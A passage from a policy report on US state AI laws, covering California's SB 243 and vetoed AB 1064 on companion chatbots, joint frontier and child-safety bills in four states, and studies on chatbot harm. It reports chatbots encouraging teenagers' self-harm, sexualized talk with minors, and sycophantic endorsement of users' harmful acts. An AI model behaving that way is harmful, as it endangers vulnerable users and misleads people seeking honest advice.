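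Nine days after SB 813 became law, Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies to advise him on placing independent verifiers inside the large developers' laboratories to check safety plans and risk assessments, and on requiring a working "kill switch" for frontier models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced their recommendations on 18 November. The agencies recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They also recommended giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI that designs its own successors.

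Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, outside audits and shutdown controls were back on his own agenda, though they remain proposals. Moses notes that California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not apply until 2028. Faster action would require an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or the use of the budget or the governor's emergency powers.

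## California's chatbot decisions of October 2025: one bill signed, one vetoed

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a chatbot bill by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, a chatbot bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped he would sign both.

Both bills passed the legislature by wide margins. In the final votes, SB 243 passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). AB 1064 passed the Senate 31 to 6, with Wiener in favour, and the Assembly 60 to 8, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). The legislature did not override the veto of AB 1064, though those majorities were large enough to do so.

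### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives operators some duties toward all users and others only toward minors. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human; New York requires that notice regardless. California also requires operators to warn every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

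California's law bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a crisis protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and publishes the details on its website. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must at least refer that person to a crisis hotline or text line. The law covers the chatbot's replies as well as what the user writes, while New York's expressly covers only what the user writes. The chatbot's replies are the main subject of the Raine complaint.

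SB 243 requires operators to maintain the protocol but does not expressly require them to comply with it, whereas SB 53 expressly requires large developers to comply with their safety plans. If a chatbot gave a teenager instructions for self-harm despite a published protocol, the family would have to persuade a court that the operator had not really maintained it. The protocol can also reduce users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, to detect a crisis, operators may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

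For a user whom the operator knows to be a minor, there are three more duties:

- tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, even if nobody would be misled;
- at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

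The rule on sexual content is narrow. It seems not to cover highly sexualized written conversation, like the months of it that Garcia's lawsuit describes, unless the chatbot produces an image or directly urges the child to do something sexual.

From 1 July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report injuries or deaths. The office will publish data from these reports, whereas the incident reports that AI developers file under SB 53 are exempt from the public records law. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the operator's detector has become more sensitive.

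SB 243 relies on private lawsuits and names no public enforcer, the reverse of New York's arrangement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If an operator left out 20 reminders and a court counted each as a violation, an injured minor could recover at least $20,000. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that operators could face lawsuits over a glitch in the reminders. The injury requirement should stop most such suits, since a teenager who missed a reminder but was not harmed probably has no claim.

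### Is ChatGPT a companion chatbot?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Such a system shows human-like features and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Because the definition says "capable", the law can apply even if a company did not design its chatbot for companionship, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). If users can have human-like conversations with the chatbot over many exchanges, the law probably covers it.

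There are three exemptions. The first covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The second covers video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third covers stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

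ChatGPT does not seem to fit any of SB 243's exceptions. People use it for work, but not only for work, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* stresses the word "only". The legislative record is less clear. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with platforms marketed as companions. It also reports TechNet's objection that the definition still included general-purpose models. TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need. In April 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots. That reading fits the bill's wording better, and it means SB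 243 would cover conversations like Adam Raine's, which New York's law might not.

### When an operator knows that a user is a minor

The three duties toward minors apply only if the operator "knows" the user's age, and SB 243 doesn't require operators to ask. An operator that collects little information about its users may therefore have fewer duties to them than a more careful competitor. In *SB 243 Remove Support* (Haworth, 2025), the director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight California told Padilla that operators had a history of ignoring such knowledge requirements.

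Another California law, AB 1043, closes part of the gap. It requires operating systems and app stores to collect users' ages and pass an age range to app developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in January 2026 that a developer who receives the age range counts as having actual knowledge of it, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. The developer may not receive an age range when a teenager opens the same chatbot in a web browser. ZwillGen advises operators to apply the age range from the app to the same person's web account, but that does not help with a user who has never installed the app.

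SB 243 also leaves open whether an operator counts as knowing that a user is a minor when the only evidence is in the conversation. A user might mention ninth-grade homework or an approaching sixteenth birthday, which the company's software would process but perhaps no employee would read.

### AB 1064 and the test of capability

Bauer-Kahan's bill started from the product. The version that reached Newsom, reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six things:

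- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without supervision by a licensed professional, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or do something illegal;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires above factual accuracy or the child's safety;
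- putting engagement ahead of the other five safeguards.

Suppose a companion chatbot's operator has trained the model never to urge minors into sexual conduct and has added a filter. In tests, the training and filter together stop 9,999 of every 10,000 such replies. The operator has probably met its duty under SB 243, because these measures look reasonable and one bad reply would not change that. Under AB 1064, the same test result could bar the operator from offering the chatbot to minors at all, because the operator knows the chatbot can produce such a reply, which makes the harm foreseeable. Offering the chatbot to minors would itself be the violation, even if no child had yet received a bad reply.

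A company can meet a reasonable-measures duty through its efforts, but whether it passes a capability test depends on what its product can do. The difference is particularly large for language models because a model can give different answers to the same question. An operator can make a harmful reply rare but can hardly prove that it will never occur.

In January 2026 Padilla proposed an intermediate standard in SB 300, which would replace "reasonable measures" in SB 243 with a plain duty to prevent sexually explicit material. An operator could still offer the chatbot but would break the law each time such material got through, however hard it had tried to prevent it. TechNet and its allies objected that this change would "fundamentally alter the legal standard".

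AB 1064 was also stricter about age and penalties. Until the end of 2026, its ban would have applied only if the operator actually knew that a user was a child. From January 2027, the operator would have had to treat a user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, or $25 million for 1,000 children if a court had counted each child with access as a violation. Children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, could have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

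### How SB 243 lost its supporters and gained new ones

Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, sponsored AB 1064 but had supported SB 243 first. When Padilla announced SB 243 in February 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) praised it for restricting engagement tactics harmful to minors and requiring operators to report instances of harm. As late as July, the bill would have required reasonable steps against strategies that manipulate users emotionally to keep them talking. It would also have required a notice to every user before an interaction and every three hours in long sessions, according to the California Legislature's July analysis.

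Amendments on 4 September removed much of this. They limited the general notice to cases where users would be misled, and the reminder every three hours to known minors. They replaced outside audits with the operators' own reports and exempted some smart speakers and video games. The final law has no rule against manipulative engagement strategies. Haworth withdrew Tech Oversight California's support on 7 September, also objecting to the delay of reporting until July 2027. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support as well.

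By contrast, several industry groups that had opposed both bills came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064 after winning these concessions, according to *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) considered it more reasonable than AB 1064. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, an investor-led coalition of start-ups, still opposed both bills.

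Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments, and Padilla confirmed that he was working with the office. The October decisions are less surprising given that Newsom signed a bill his own staff had helped to shape. Padilla defended the compromise, saying that a bill needs both the legislature and the governor to protect anyone. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called the changes to SB 243 "very disappointing" and AB 1064 "the bill that matters".

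Amendments on 5 September also narrowed AB 1064. They removed its whistleblower protections and its limits on training AI with children's information, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). They also confined the bill to companion chatbots. But they kept the capability test, which the industry disliked most.

Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The lobbying figures Lima-Strong collected are smaller. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, or about $500,000 in all. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000. These sums cover many bills and exclude the decisive third quarter and spending by individual companies, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim. The American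 Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on digital ads over three months. More than two dozen of the ads opposed AB 1064 with the warning that it would "hurt classrooms".

AB 1064 also had powerful supporters, including Attorney General Rob Bonta. The governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, appeared with Bauer-Kahan at an event for child safety laws and called regulation essential.

### Would AB 1064 have kept minors off chatbots?

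In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's goal and called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent." But he objected that its restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He thought adolescents had to learn to use such systems safely and judge what they produce. He cited SB 243 as a measure already taken, and wrote that it would "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for minors. This overstates the law, which requires reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.

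For any chatbot that met the bill's definition, his fear was sound. AB 1064's findings state that safety measures work less well in long conversations and that harmful replies become more likely over time. If so, almost any operator could foresee a failure. The item on validation would have been especially hard to satisfy. Language models tend to flatter their users, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of a ChatGPT update after four days because it made the chatbot too flattering. The Assembly's analysis describes the item as a ban on "excessive sycophancy", but the item itself is not limited to excessive cases.

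Opponents raised harder cases. General advice on losing weight might help most teenagers but encourage another's eating disorder, which the chatbot could not know about unless the user mentioned it. A seven-year-old might ask whether Santa is real. The eating-disorder example is difficult, though a court might decide that neutral information is not encouragement. The Santa example is weaker, because a chatbot could avoid validating a false belief by suggesting that the child ask a parent. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported critics' related complaint that the bill would leave companies and regulators to decide what is factual.

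Newsom's case is weaker on whether the bill would have kept minors off chatbots in general. AB 1064 borrowed most of New York's definition, so it covered only chatbots that combined three features: memory of earlier interactions, unprompted emotional questions and ongoing dialogue on personal matters. A company could have offered minors a version without one of these features, and the capability test would not have applied to it. Memory looks like the easiest to remove, since a company can switch it off for an account. An assistant without memory could still help with homework or teach a teenager how AI works.

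CCIA (2025) and four allied groups asked Newsom for a veto in a letter arguing that the definition's three features might cover "effectively all chatbots". They wrote that most chatbots retain some context, that most will discuss personal matters if a user raises them, and that even checking whether a user needs anything might count as asking an emotional question. Their complaint about vagueness had merit, because if "prior interactions" included earlier messages in the same conversation, switching off memory between sessions would not have been enough to take a chatbot outside the definition. The exemption for research and technical assistance was also narrower than New York's, because it covered only systems designed and marketed "solely" for such uses.

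But one of the signatories, CalBroadband (the California Broadband & Video Association), later undercut the argument. It opposed a 2026 chatbot bill for using SB 243's definition, which it considered too broad, and recommended New York's definition, the model for the one in AB 1064. An association trying to narrow a law would be unlikely to recommend a definition that covered all chatbots.

Some of the letter's other objections were weaker still. CCIA warned that children would pretend to be adults and so expose operators to liability, although AB 1064 protected operators that had reasonably determined a user's age. It also said the state could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. CCIA got those figures by applying forecasts of AI's total effect on the economy to California's tax receipts, which assumes that a bill about minors and companion chatbots could cost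 the state nearly all the gains from AI. The letter's constitutional objection was more serious. Minors have a First Amendment right to receive information, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games. Newsom did not mention the constitutional objection in his veto message.

As worded, AB 1064 would probably have kept minors off chatbots with the full set of companion features, but not necessarily off all AI. Some companies might still have excluded minors altogether, because the penalties were large and it was uncertain how a court would read the bill's definition of a companion chatbot.

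### The sponsors' answer

Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the bill "basically requires" companion chatbots for children to be "safe by design". Her supporters stressed that it listed only the most harmful behaviour. Her office's summary describes the bill as preventing children from using chatbots that "exhibit harmful features". That makes it sound milder than it was, because a chatbot could fail the test without ever having exhibited the listed behaviour.

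The sponsors did not deny that some products would become unavailable to children. At a press conference in September, Common Sense Media (2025) said the bill "strictly limits" children's use of them while protecting innovation. The two sides disagreed about what to do if nobody can yet make a companion chatbot that is reliably safe for a 14-year-old. The bill's authors called letting children use such products in the meantime a "reckless social experiment" and would have made companies wait until they could meet the standard. Newsom thought that keeping adolescents away from the technology also had drawbacks. Better drafting could have settled whether a general assistant counted as a companion, but it could not have resolved this disagreement.

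After the veto, Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Steyer promised to strengthen the bill that autumn and try again in 2026. Newsom had also promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243. He signed one, Adam's Law, in September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but, according to Eichen and Leong (2026, *Adam's Law*), replaces its three duties toward minors with broader ones from July 2027.

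## Bills that joined catastrophic risk and child protection, December 2025 to spring 2026

California addressed catastrophic risk and companion chatbots in separate bills, but early in 2026 legislators in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Illinois tried to address both in a single act. Their bills followed a letter from state attorneys general and an executive order from President Trump, both of which made child safety seem a promising subject for state AI laws.

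### A letter and an executive order

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) puts the number of signatories at 42. The Attorneys General (2025) complained of sycophantic outputs, in which a model single-mindedly seeks the user's approval, and delusional outputs, which are false or likely to mislead. Delusional outputs include those in which a chatbot presents itself as human. The attorneys general linked sycophantic and delusional outputs to the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but also to deaths of adults, including a 76-year-old from New Jersey.

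The attorneys general made 16 requests in the letter. They asked the companies to submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, log incidents and corrections publicly, and provide reporting channels and protections for employees and contractors who raised concerns. They also asked the companies to test models before release, recall products they could not make safe, and keep decisions about model safety separate from those about revenue. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026.

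In their letter, the attorneys general sought to address harm in chatbot conversations with measures from frontier safety bills: audits, incident reports and protection for staff. They wanted more than SB 53 requires on audits and public incident logs. The letter created no new legal duties, but the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing law, such as the rules on defective products and deceptive practices.

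Trump signed his order two days later. The text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and sets several officials to work against state laws that conflict with it:

- The US attorney general was to form a task force within 30 days to challenge such laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money.
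- Federal agencies were to consider withholding other grants from states with conflicting laws.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The child-safety exception applies only to the last of these, the advisers' proposal. The advisers may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety or a few other subjects, such as a state's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list and funding have no such exception. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing AI companies to disclose information. The joint bills relied mainly on mandatory disclosure for both child safety and catastrophic risk.

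### Two kinds of company in one act

The design is clearest in Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), which Senator Tanya Storer introduced in January. It covered large frontier developers, defined almost exactly as in SB 53, and large chatbot providers. A large chatbot provider offers a covered chatbot in the state and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue of at least $25 million. A covered chatbot holds human-like conversations with ordinary people, is foreseeably likely to be used by minors and has at least a million monthly users. OpenAI would presumably have been both a large frontier developer and a large chatbot provider.

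This definition avoids two problems in SB 243. It covers any popular general assistant that minors are likely to use, so nobody would have to decide whether ChatGPT can meet a user's social needs. The company's duties also do not depend on whether it knows that a particular user is a minor. But the bill would not cover a companion app with 600,000 users.

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would have placed child-safety duties only on large frontier developers that ran a covered chatbot themselves. It had no separate category for chatbot providers, so a start-up that offered companions on a rented model would have had no such duties. The duties applied whichever general-purpose model the chatbot used, including one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a large developer could not have avoided them by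 switching its chatbot to a smaller model.

The Illinois and Tennessee bills used the $25 million threshold for chatbot providers, but their definition of child safety risk did not match it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) defined a child safety risk as one posed by a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. The Tennessee bill, HB 1898, had the same definition in March, according to LegiList's *HB 1898*. Read literally, the bills would have required a provider that had never trained a frontier model to write a plan for risks that its chatbot, by definition, could not pose. This looks like a drafting mistake. Nebraska avoided it by defining the risk as one from any covered chatbot.

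The table compares the four bills. The Tennessee column shows that bill as it stood in March, before the House amended it.

| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee HB 1898 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Illinois SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | Two | Two | One joint plan | One joint plan |
| Who has child-safety duties | Large frontier developers with a covered chatbot | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers | Large chatbot providers |
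| Maximum penalty for a large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Maximum penalty for a large chatbot provider | No such category | $50,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | None listed | No | Large frontier developers only |

The maximum penalties for the two kinds of company differ in dollars, but each equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company exactly at its revenue threshold. The bills left enforcement to the state's attorney general. None would have let an injured child or the child's family sue under the act, whereas California's SB 243 does allow such suits.

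### What "covered risk" combines

The bills defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk. Their definition of catastrophic risk closely followed SB 53's, but a child safety risk could concern a single child.

A child safety risk exists if a chatbot might foreseeably treat a minor in a way that, from a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and it replies with advice on how to do it. A person who gave that reply would be at least reckless, so a foreseeable chance of such replies is a child safety risk. Under this test, a court does not have to decide what the program intended.

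The definition covers the worst harm from chatbot interactions but leaves out much of the rest. Sexual role-play with a minor would count only if it risked causing injury or severe distress, and emotional dependence might not count until it had caused serious harm. AB 1064 had covered erotic interactions whether or not they caused harm.

A company with child-safety duties had to publish a plan and follow it. Whether the plan stood alone or formed part of a joint one, it had to describe how the company:

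- assesses the risks to children and reduces them;
- uses outside parties to check the risks and the safeguards;
- takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice;
- decides when to update the plan;
- identifies and responds to child safety incidents;
- makes sure that its staff carry out the plan.

The company also had to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments before putting a new or substantially changed model into its chatbot, or at the same time in Nebraska and Illinois. In substance, this was SB 53's safety plan applied to children. It did not require a crisis protocol, reminders that the chatbot is artificial, or limits on sexual content. A company could comply with weak safeguards as long as it described them accurately.

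The catastrophic-risk provisions of the bills improved on SB 53 in one important respect. All four bills would have required a developer to report two kinds of incident even if nobody was hurt: the theft of model weights, and a loss of control over a model if the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protected

The joint bills would have protected more whistleblowers than SB 53, which covers only safety staff. Utah's bill would have protected any employee of a frontier developer, and Nebraska's any employee of a large frontier developer or large chatbot provider. Both bills would have let employees report a specific and substantial danger to the health or safety of a minor, as well as dangers to the public and violations of the act. For example, a product designer could have reported that her company had skipped its promised tests on self-harm.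 SB 53 probably would not cover her, and the danger would not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

The two bills differed in where such a report could go. Under Nebraska's bill, an employee could report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to fix the problem. Utah's bill protected written reports to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and reports through the company's own channel. It also let an employee punished for reporting win double back pay, but the employee might have to pay the employer's legal costs if the case had no reasonable basis.

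Illinois's SB 3261 relied on the state's general Whistleblower Act, barring frontier developers and large chatbot providers from using contracts or policies to prevent disclosures protected by that act. LegiList's March summary of the Tennessee bill lists no protection against retaliation, although the bill does allow the attorney general to pass on "reports from employees". The Utah, Nebraska and Illinois bills required only large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, so staff at a company that only offered a chatbot would not have been guaranteed one.

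### How the four bills failed

In Utah, the House committee approved HB 286 on 27 January 2026 by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent, according to its chair (Hawkins, 2026). In the floor debate, Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam, evidently Adam Raine. He said that the company had rushed out the chatbot to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. Whether OpenAI skipped its own procedures is for a court to decide. The story was a good argument for a joint bill because it connected a child's death to the central duty in the frontier laws, which is to follow a published plan.

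The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside without a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that the White House objected a few days before this motion. But the bill's history, in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, dates the circling to 5 February, and the White House's memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is dated a week later, 12 February. The one-sentence memo calls the bill "unfixable" and says it goes against the administration's AI agenda.

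So the memo cannot have caused the first delay, but White House pressure might have. Axios reported after the memo that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, which would put the first conversations around the beginning of February. According to Axios' source, the officials did not suggest any changes that would make the bill acceptable.

Near the end of the session, House Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore objected that it was meant to shape a general technology, unlike Utah's earlier AI laws, which dealt with particular products. Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after using AI-driven platforms asked state leaders to reconsider. The bill went back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and died on 6 March.

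Utah's leaders had backed another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which dealt only with companion chatbots and not catastrophic risk. It passed the House 68 to 1 but still failed in the Senate on 5 March, by 12 votes to 15, according to the Better Utah Institute.

Tennessee's HB 1898, by Representative Jason Zachary, got further. It passed three House panels without a vote against it, and on 16 April the full House approved an amended version 94 to 0, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* records. The day before, the Senate had sent its own version, SB 2171, back to committee. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* lists that version as dead on 24 April. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state research commission, confirms that the bill did not pass. The legislature turned two other chatbot bills into requests for studies and passed only a ban on chatbots that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals.

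Nebraska's bill had its hearing on 9 February. Supporters who testified included the Secure AI Project (an AI safety non-profit), Mothers Against Media Addiction, the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Nobody testified against it, but the committee voted 7 to 0 to replace its entire text with another senator's chatbot bill. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026), the substitute would have made chatbot companies put users' psychological well-being ahead of profit, barred minors from human-like AI features and let users sue. It dropped the original provisions on frontier developers' safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers.

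The substitute also failed when the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083*. Nebraska instead enacted parts of LB 1185, a chatbot bill that the same committee had heard on the same day as LB 1083. FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* records that those parts went into another bill, LB 525. Google and two business groups had testified in favour of LB 1185, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). Storer and eight colleagues proposed a study of the risks that her bill had addressed, in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026).

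In Illinois, SB 3261 went to a Senate subcommittee on 18 February, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261*. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, then put forward SB 315, which became law. The Illinois Senate Democrats described SB 315 as a measure on catastrophic risk, and Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that it kept the idea of outside auditors. A separate bill with rules for companion chatbots was still in committee on 22 May, according to LegiList's *SB 3262*. SB 315 kept the frontier half of the joint bill, while the law Nebraska eventually passed covered only chatbots.

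### What sponsors gained and lost by joining the two

A company that both trains models and runs a chatbot could have met the Nebraska or Illinois requirement with a single plan. This would have saved little work, since the plan still needed separate parts for catastrophic risk and child safety, and Utah and Tennessee required two plans anyway. A single reporting channel seems more useful than a single plan, because an attorney general who received several reports about one chatbot could ask whether the underlying model had a fault that also mattered in its other uses. The wider whistleblower rules would also have covered employees who noticed a danger but did not work on catastrophic risk.

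The main gain from combining the two subjects was political, since a Catholic conference and a group of mothers probably would not have testified for a bill only about stolen model weights. Their support may not have extended to the frontier half of the bill. The Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance also testified for the chatbot bill that the committee substituted for Storer's, so they could get much of what they wanted without any rules on frontier models. In Utah, a January poll obtained by the Deseret News found that more than 90% of voters supported every component of HB 286. That suggests the frontier half was not unpopular, although voters rarely reject safety measures when a pollster describes them one at a time.

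A joint bill also gives more companies a reason to oppose it and gives opponents two parts to criticize. CCIA's *HB 1898* (2026) objected to both parts of the Tennessee bill. On child safety, the trade association argued that the bill imposed design requirements during model development, although companies usually add features such as parental controls later, in the finished product. This objection does not fit the bill as LegiList summarized it, which placed the duties on chatbot providers and set no requirements for model design. CCIA also said that the bill used an outdated idea of catastrophic risk that California had abandoned, but the March definition is very close to the one in SB 53.

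The joint bills treated catastrophic risk more strictly than child safety. Frontier developers had 24 hours to tell the authorities about a critical safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies had 15 days to report a child safety incident, even if their chatbot was encouraging a child's suicide plans. The Illinois bill would have barred large frontier developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and would have made them hire an auditor each year. It had no similar ban or audit for chatbots that endangered children.

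The bills also applied to chatbots a method designed for catastrophic risk, requiring disclosure without setting safety standards. That method is harder to justify for chatbots, since New York and California had already required operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. Sponsors could have included that duty in a joint bill alongside the plan. As drafted, the bills would have given children less specific protection than the chatbot laws already in force, but would have required companies to disclose more about how they assess the risks.

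### Testing the child-safety exception

Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who had also testified for Nebraska's bill, told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council in April that HB 1898 fell within the administration's exceptions because it dealt with child safety and transparency and set no rules for how companies must build their models. He added that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the Senate's version incorporated its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

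Utah's HB 286 also combined child safety with transparency and set no rules for building models, but those features were not enough to protect it, and the White House rejected it outright. *White House AI Policy Update*, from the law firm Mintz, similarly points out that the order does not exempt every state law with a child-safety rationale.

The Utah case shows that the exception did not stop the White House from lobbying against a joint bill, but it leaves open how Congress or a court would treat one that had passed. The memo cited neither the executive order nor any legal ground, and the bill died before there was a law for the task force to challenge.

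The order's wording suggests that a joint act would get partial protection at best. The exception covers state laws "relating to" child safety protections, which fits a child protection plan but hardly fits a plan about biological weapons. If Congress followed the order, it might preempt the catastrophic-risk half of the act and leave the child-safety half. Utah's bill had a severability clause, which keeps the rest of an act in force when a court strikes down part of it, so the child-safety half might have survived. Even that half could still have faced a lawsuit or cost the state federal money, because the exception does not cover lawsuits or funding.

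The White House's dealings with Tennessee suggest that it did not object to every joint bill. But the only evidence is a supporter's account, StateScoop could not establish which changes the administration had asked for, and the administration may have reviewed the bill without approving it. Tennessee's version may have been easier for the administration to accept because, according to CCIA, the whole act would have become void once a federal AI framework was enacted. Tennessee's rules for children would then have lapsed along with its rules for frontier developers, even if Congress had left child safety to the states, so the child-safety half would have lost its main advantage under the executive order.

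## What studies found about chatbot harm and about the legal remedies

Lawsuits and parents' testimony prompted the first chatbot bills, before legislators had much research to cite. By spring 2026, California's legislative committees were quoting experiments on how chatbots affect their users. The research supports several of lawmakers' worries, but most participants were adults and the researchers usually set out to measure harm, so the results bear only indirectly on many of the legal duties.

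### Minors' use and the reported benefits

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one regularly, and 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, role-play or practising conversation. Up to a third had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

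Other figures are lower. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that about half of teenagers used companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support at 12%. The surveys measured different things, and trying a chatbot once is very different from depending on it, but even 11% of American teenagers is a large number of children.

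The Assembly committee also described benefits to users, who value the comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment that chatbots offer. Many use a companion alongside their human relationships. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how far chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and several in which companion users were lonelier than average. Both findings could be right if lonely people seek out chatbots and get some relief from them.

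### What agreement does to people's judgment

The Assembly committee and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) both quoted a study on sycophancy that the journal *Science* published in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models three sets of prompts and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned:

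- On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, including deceptive and illegal ones, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

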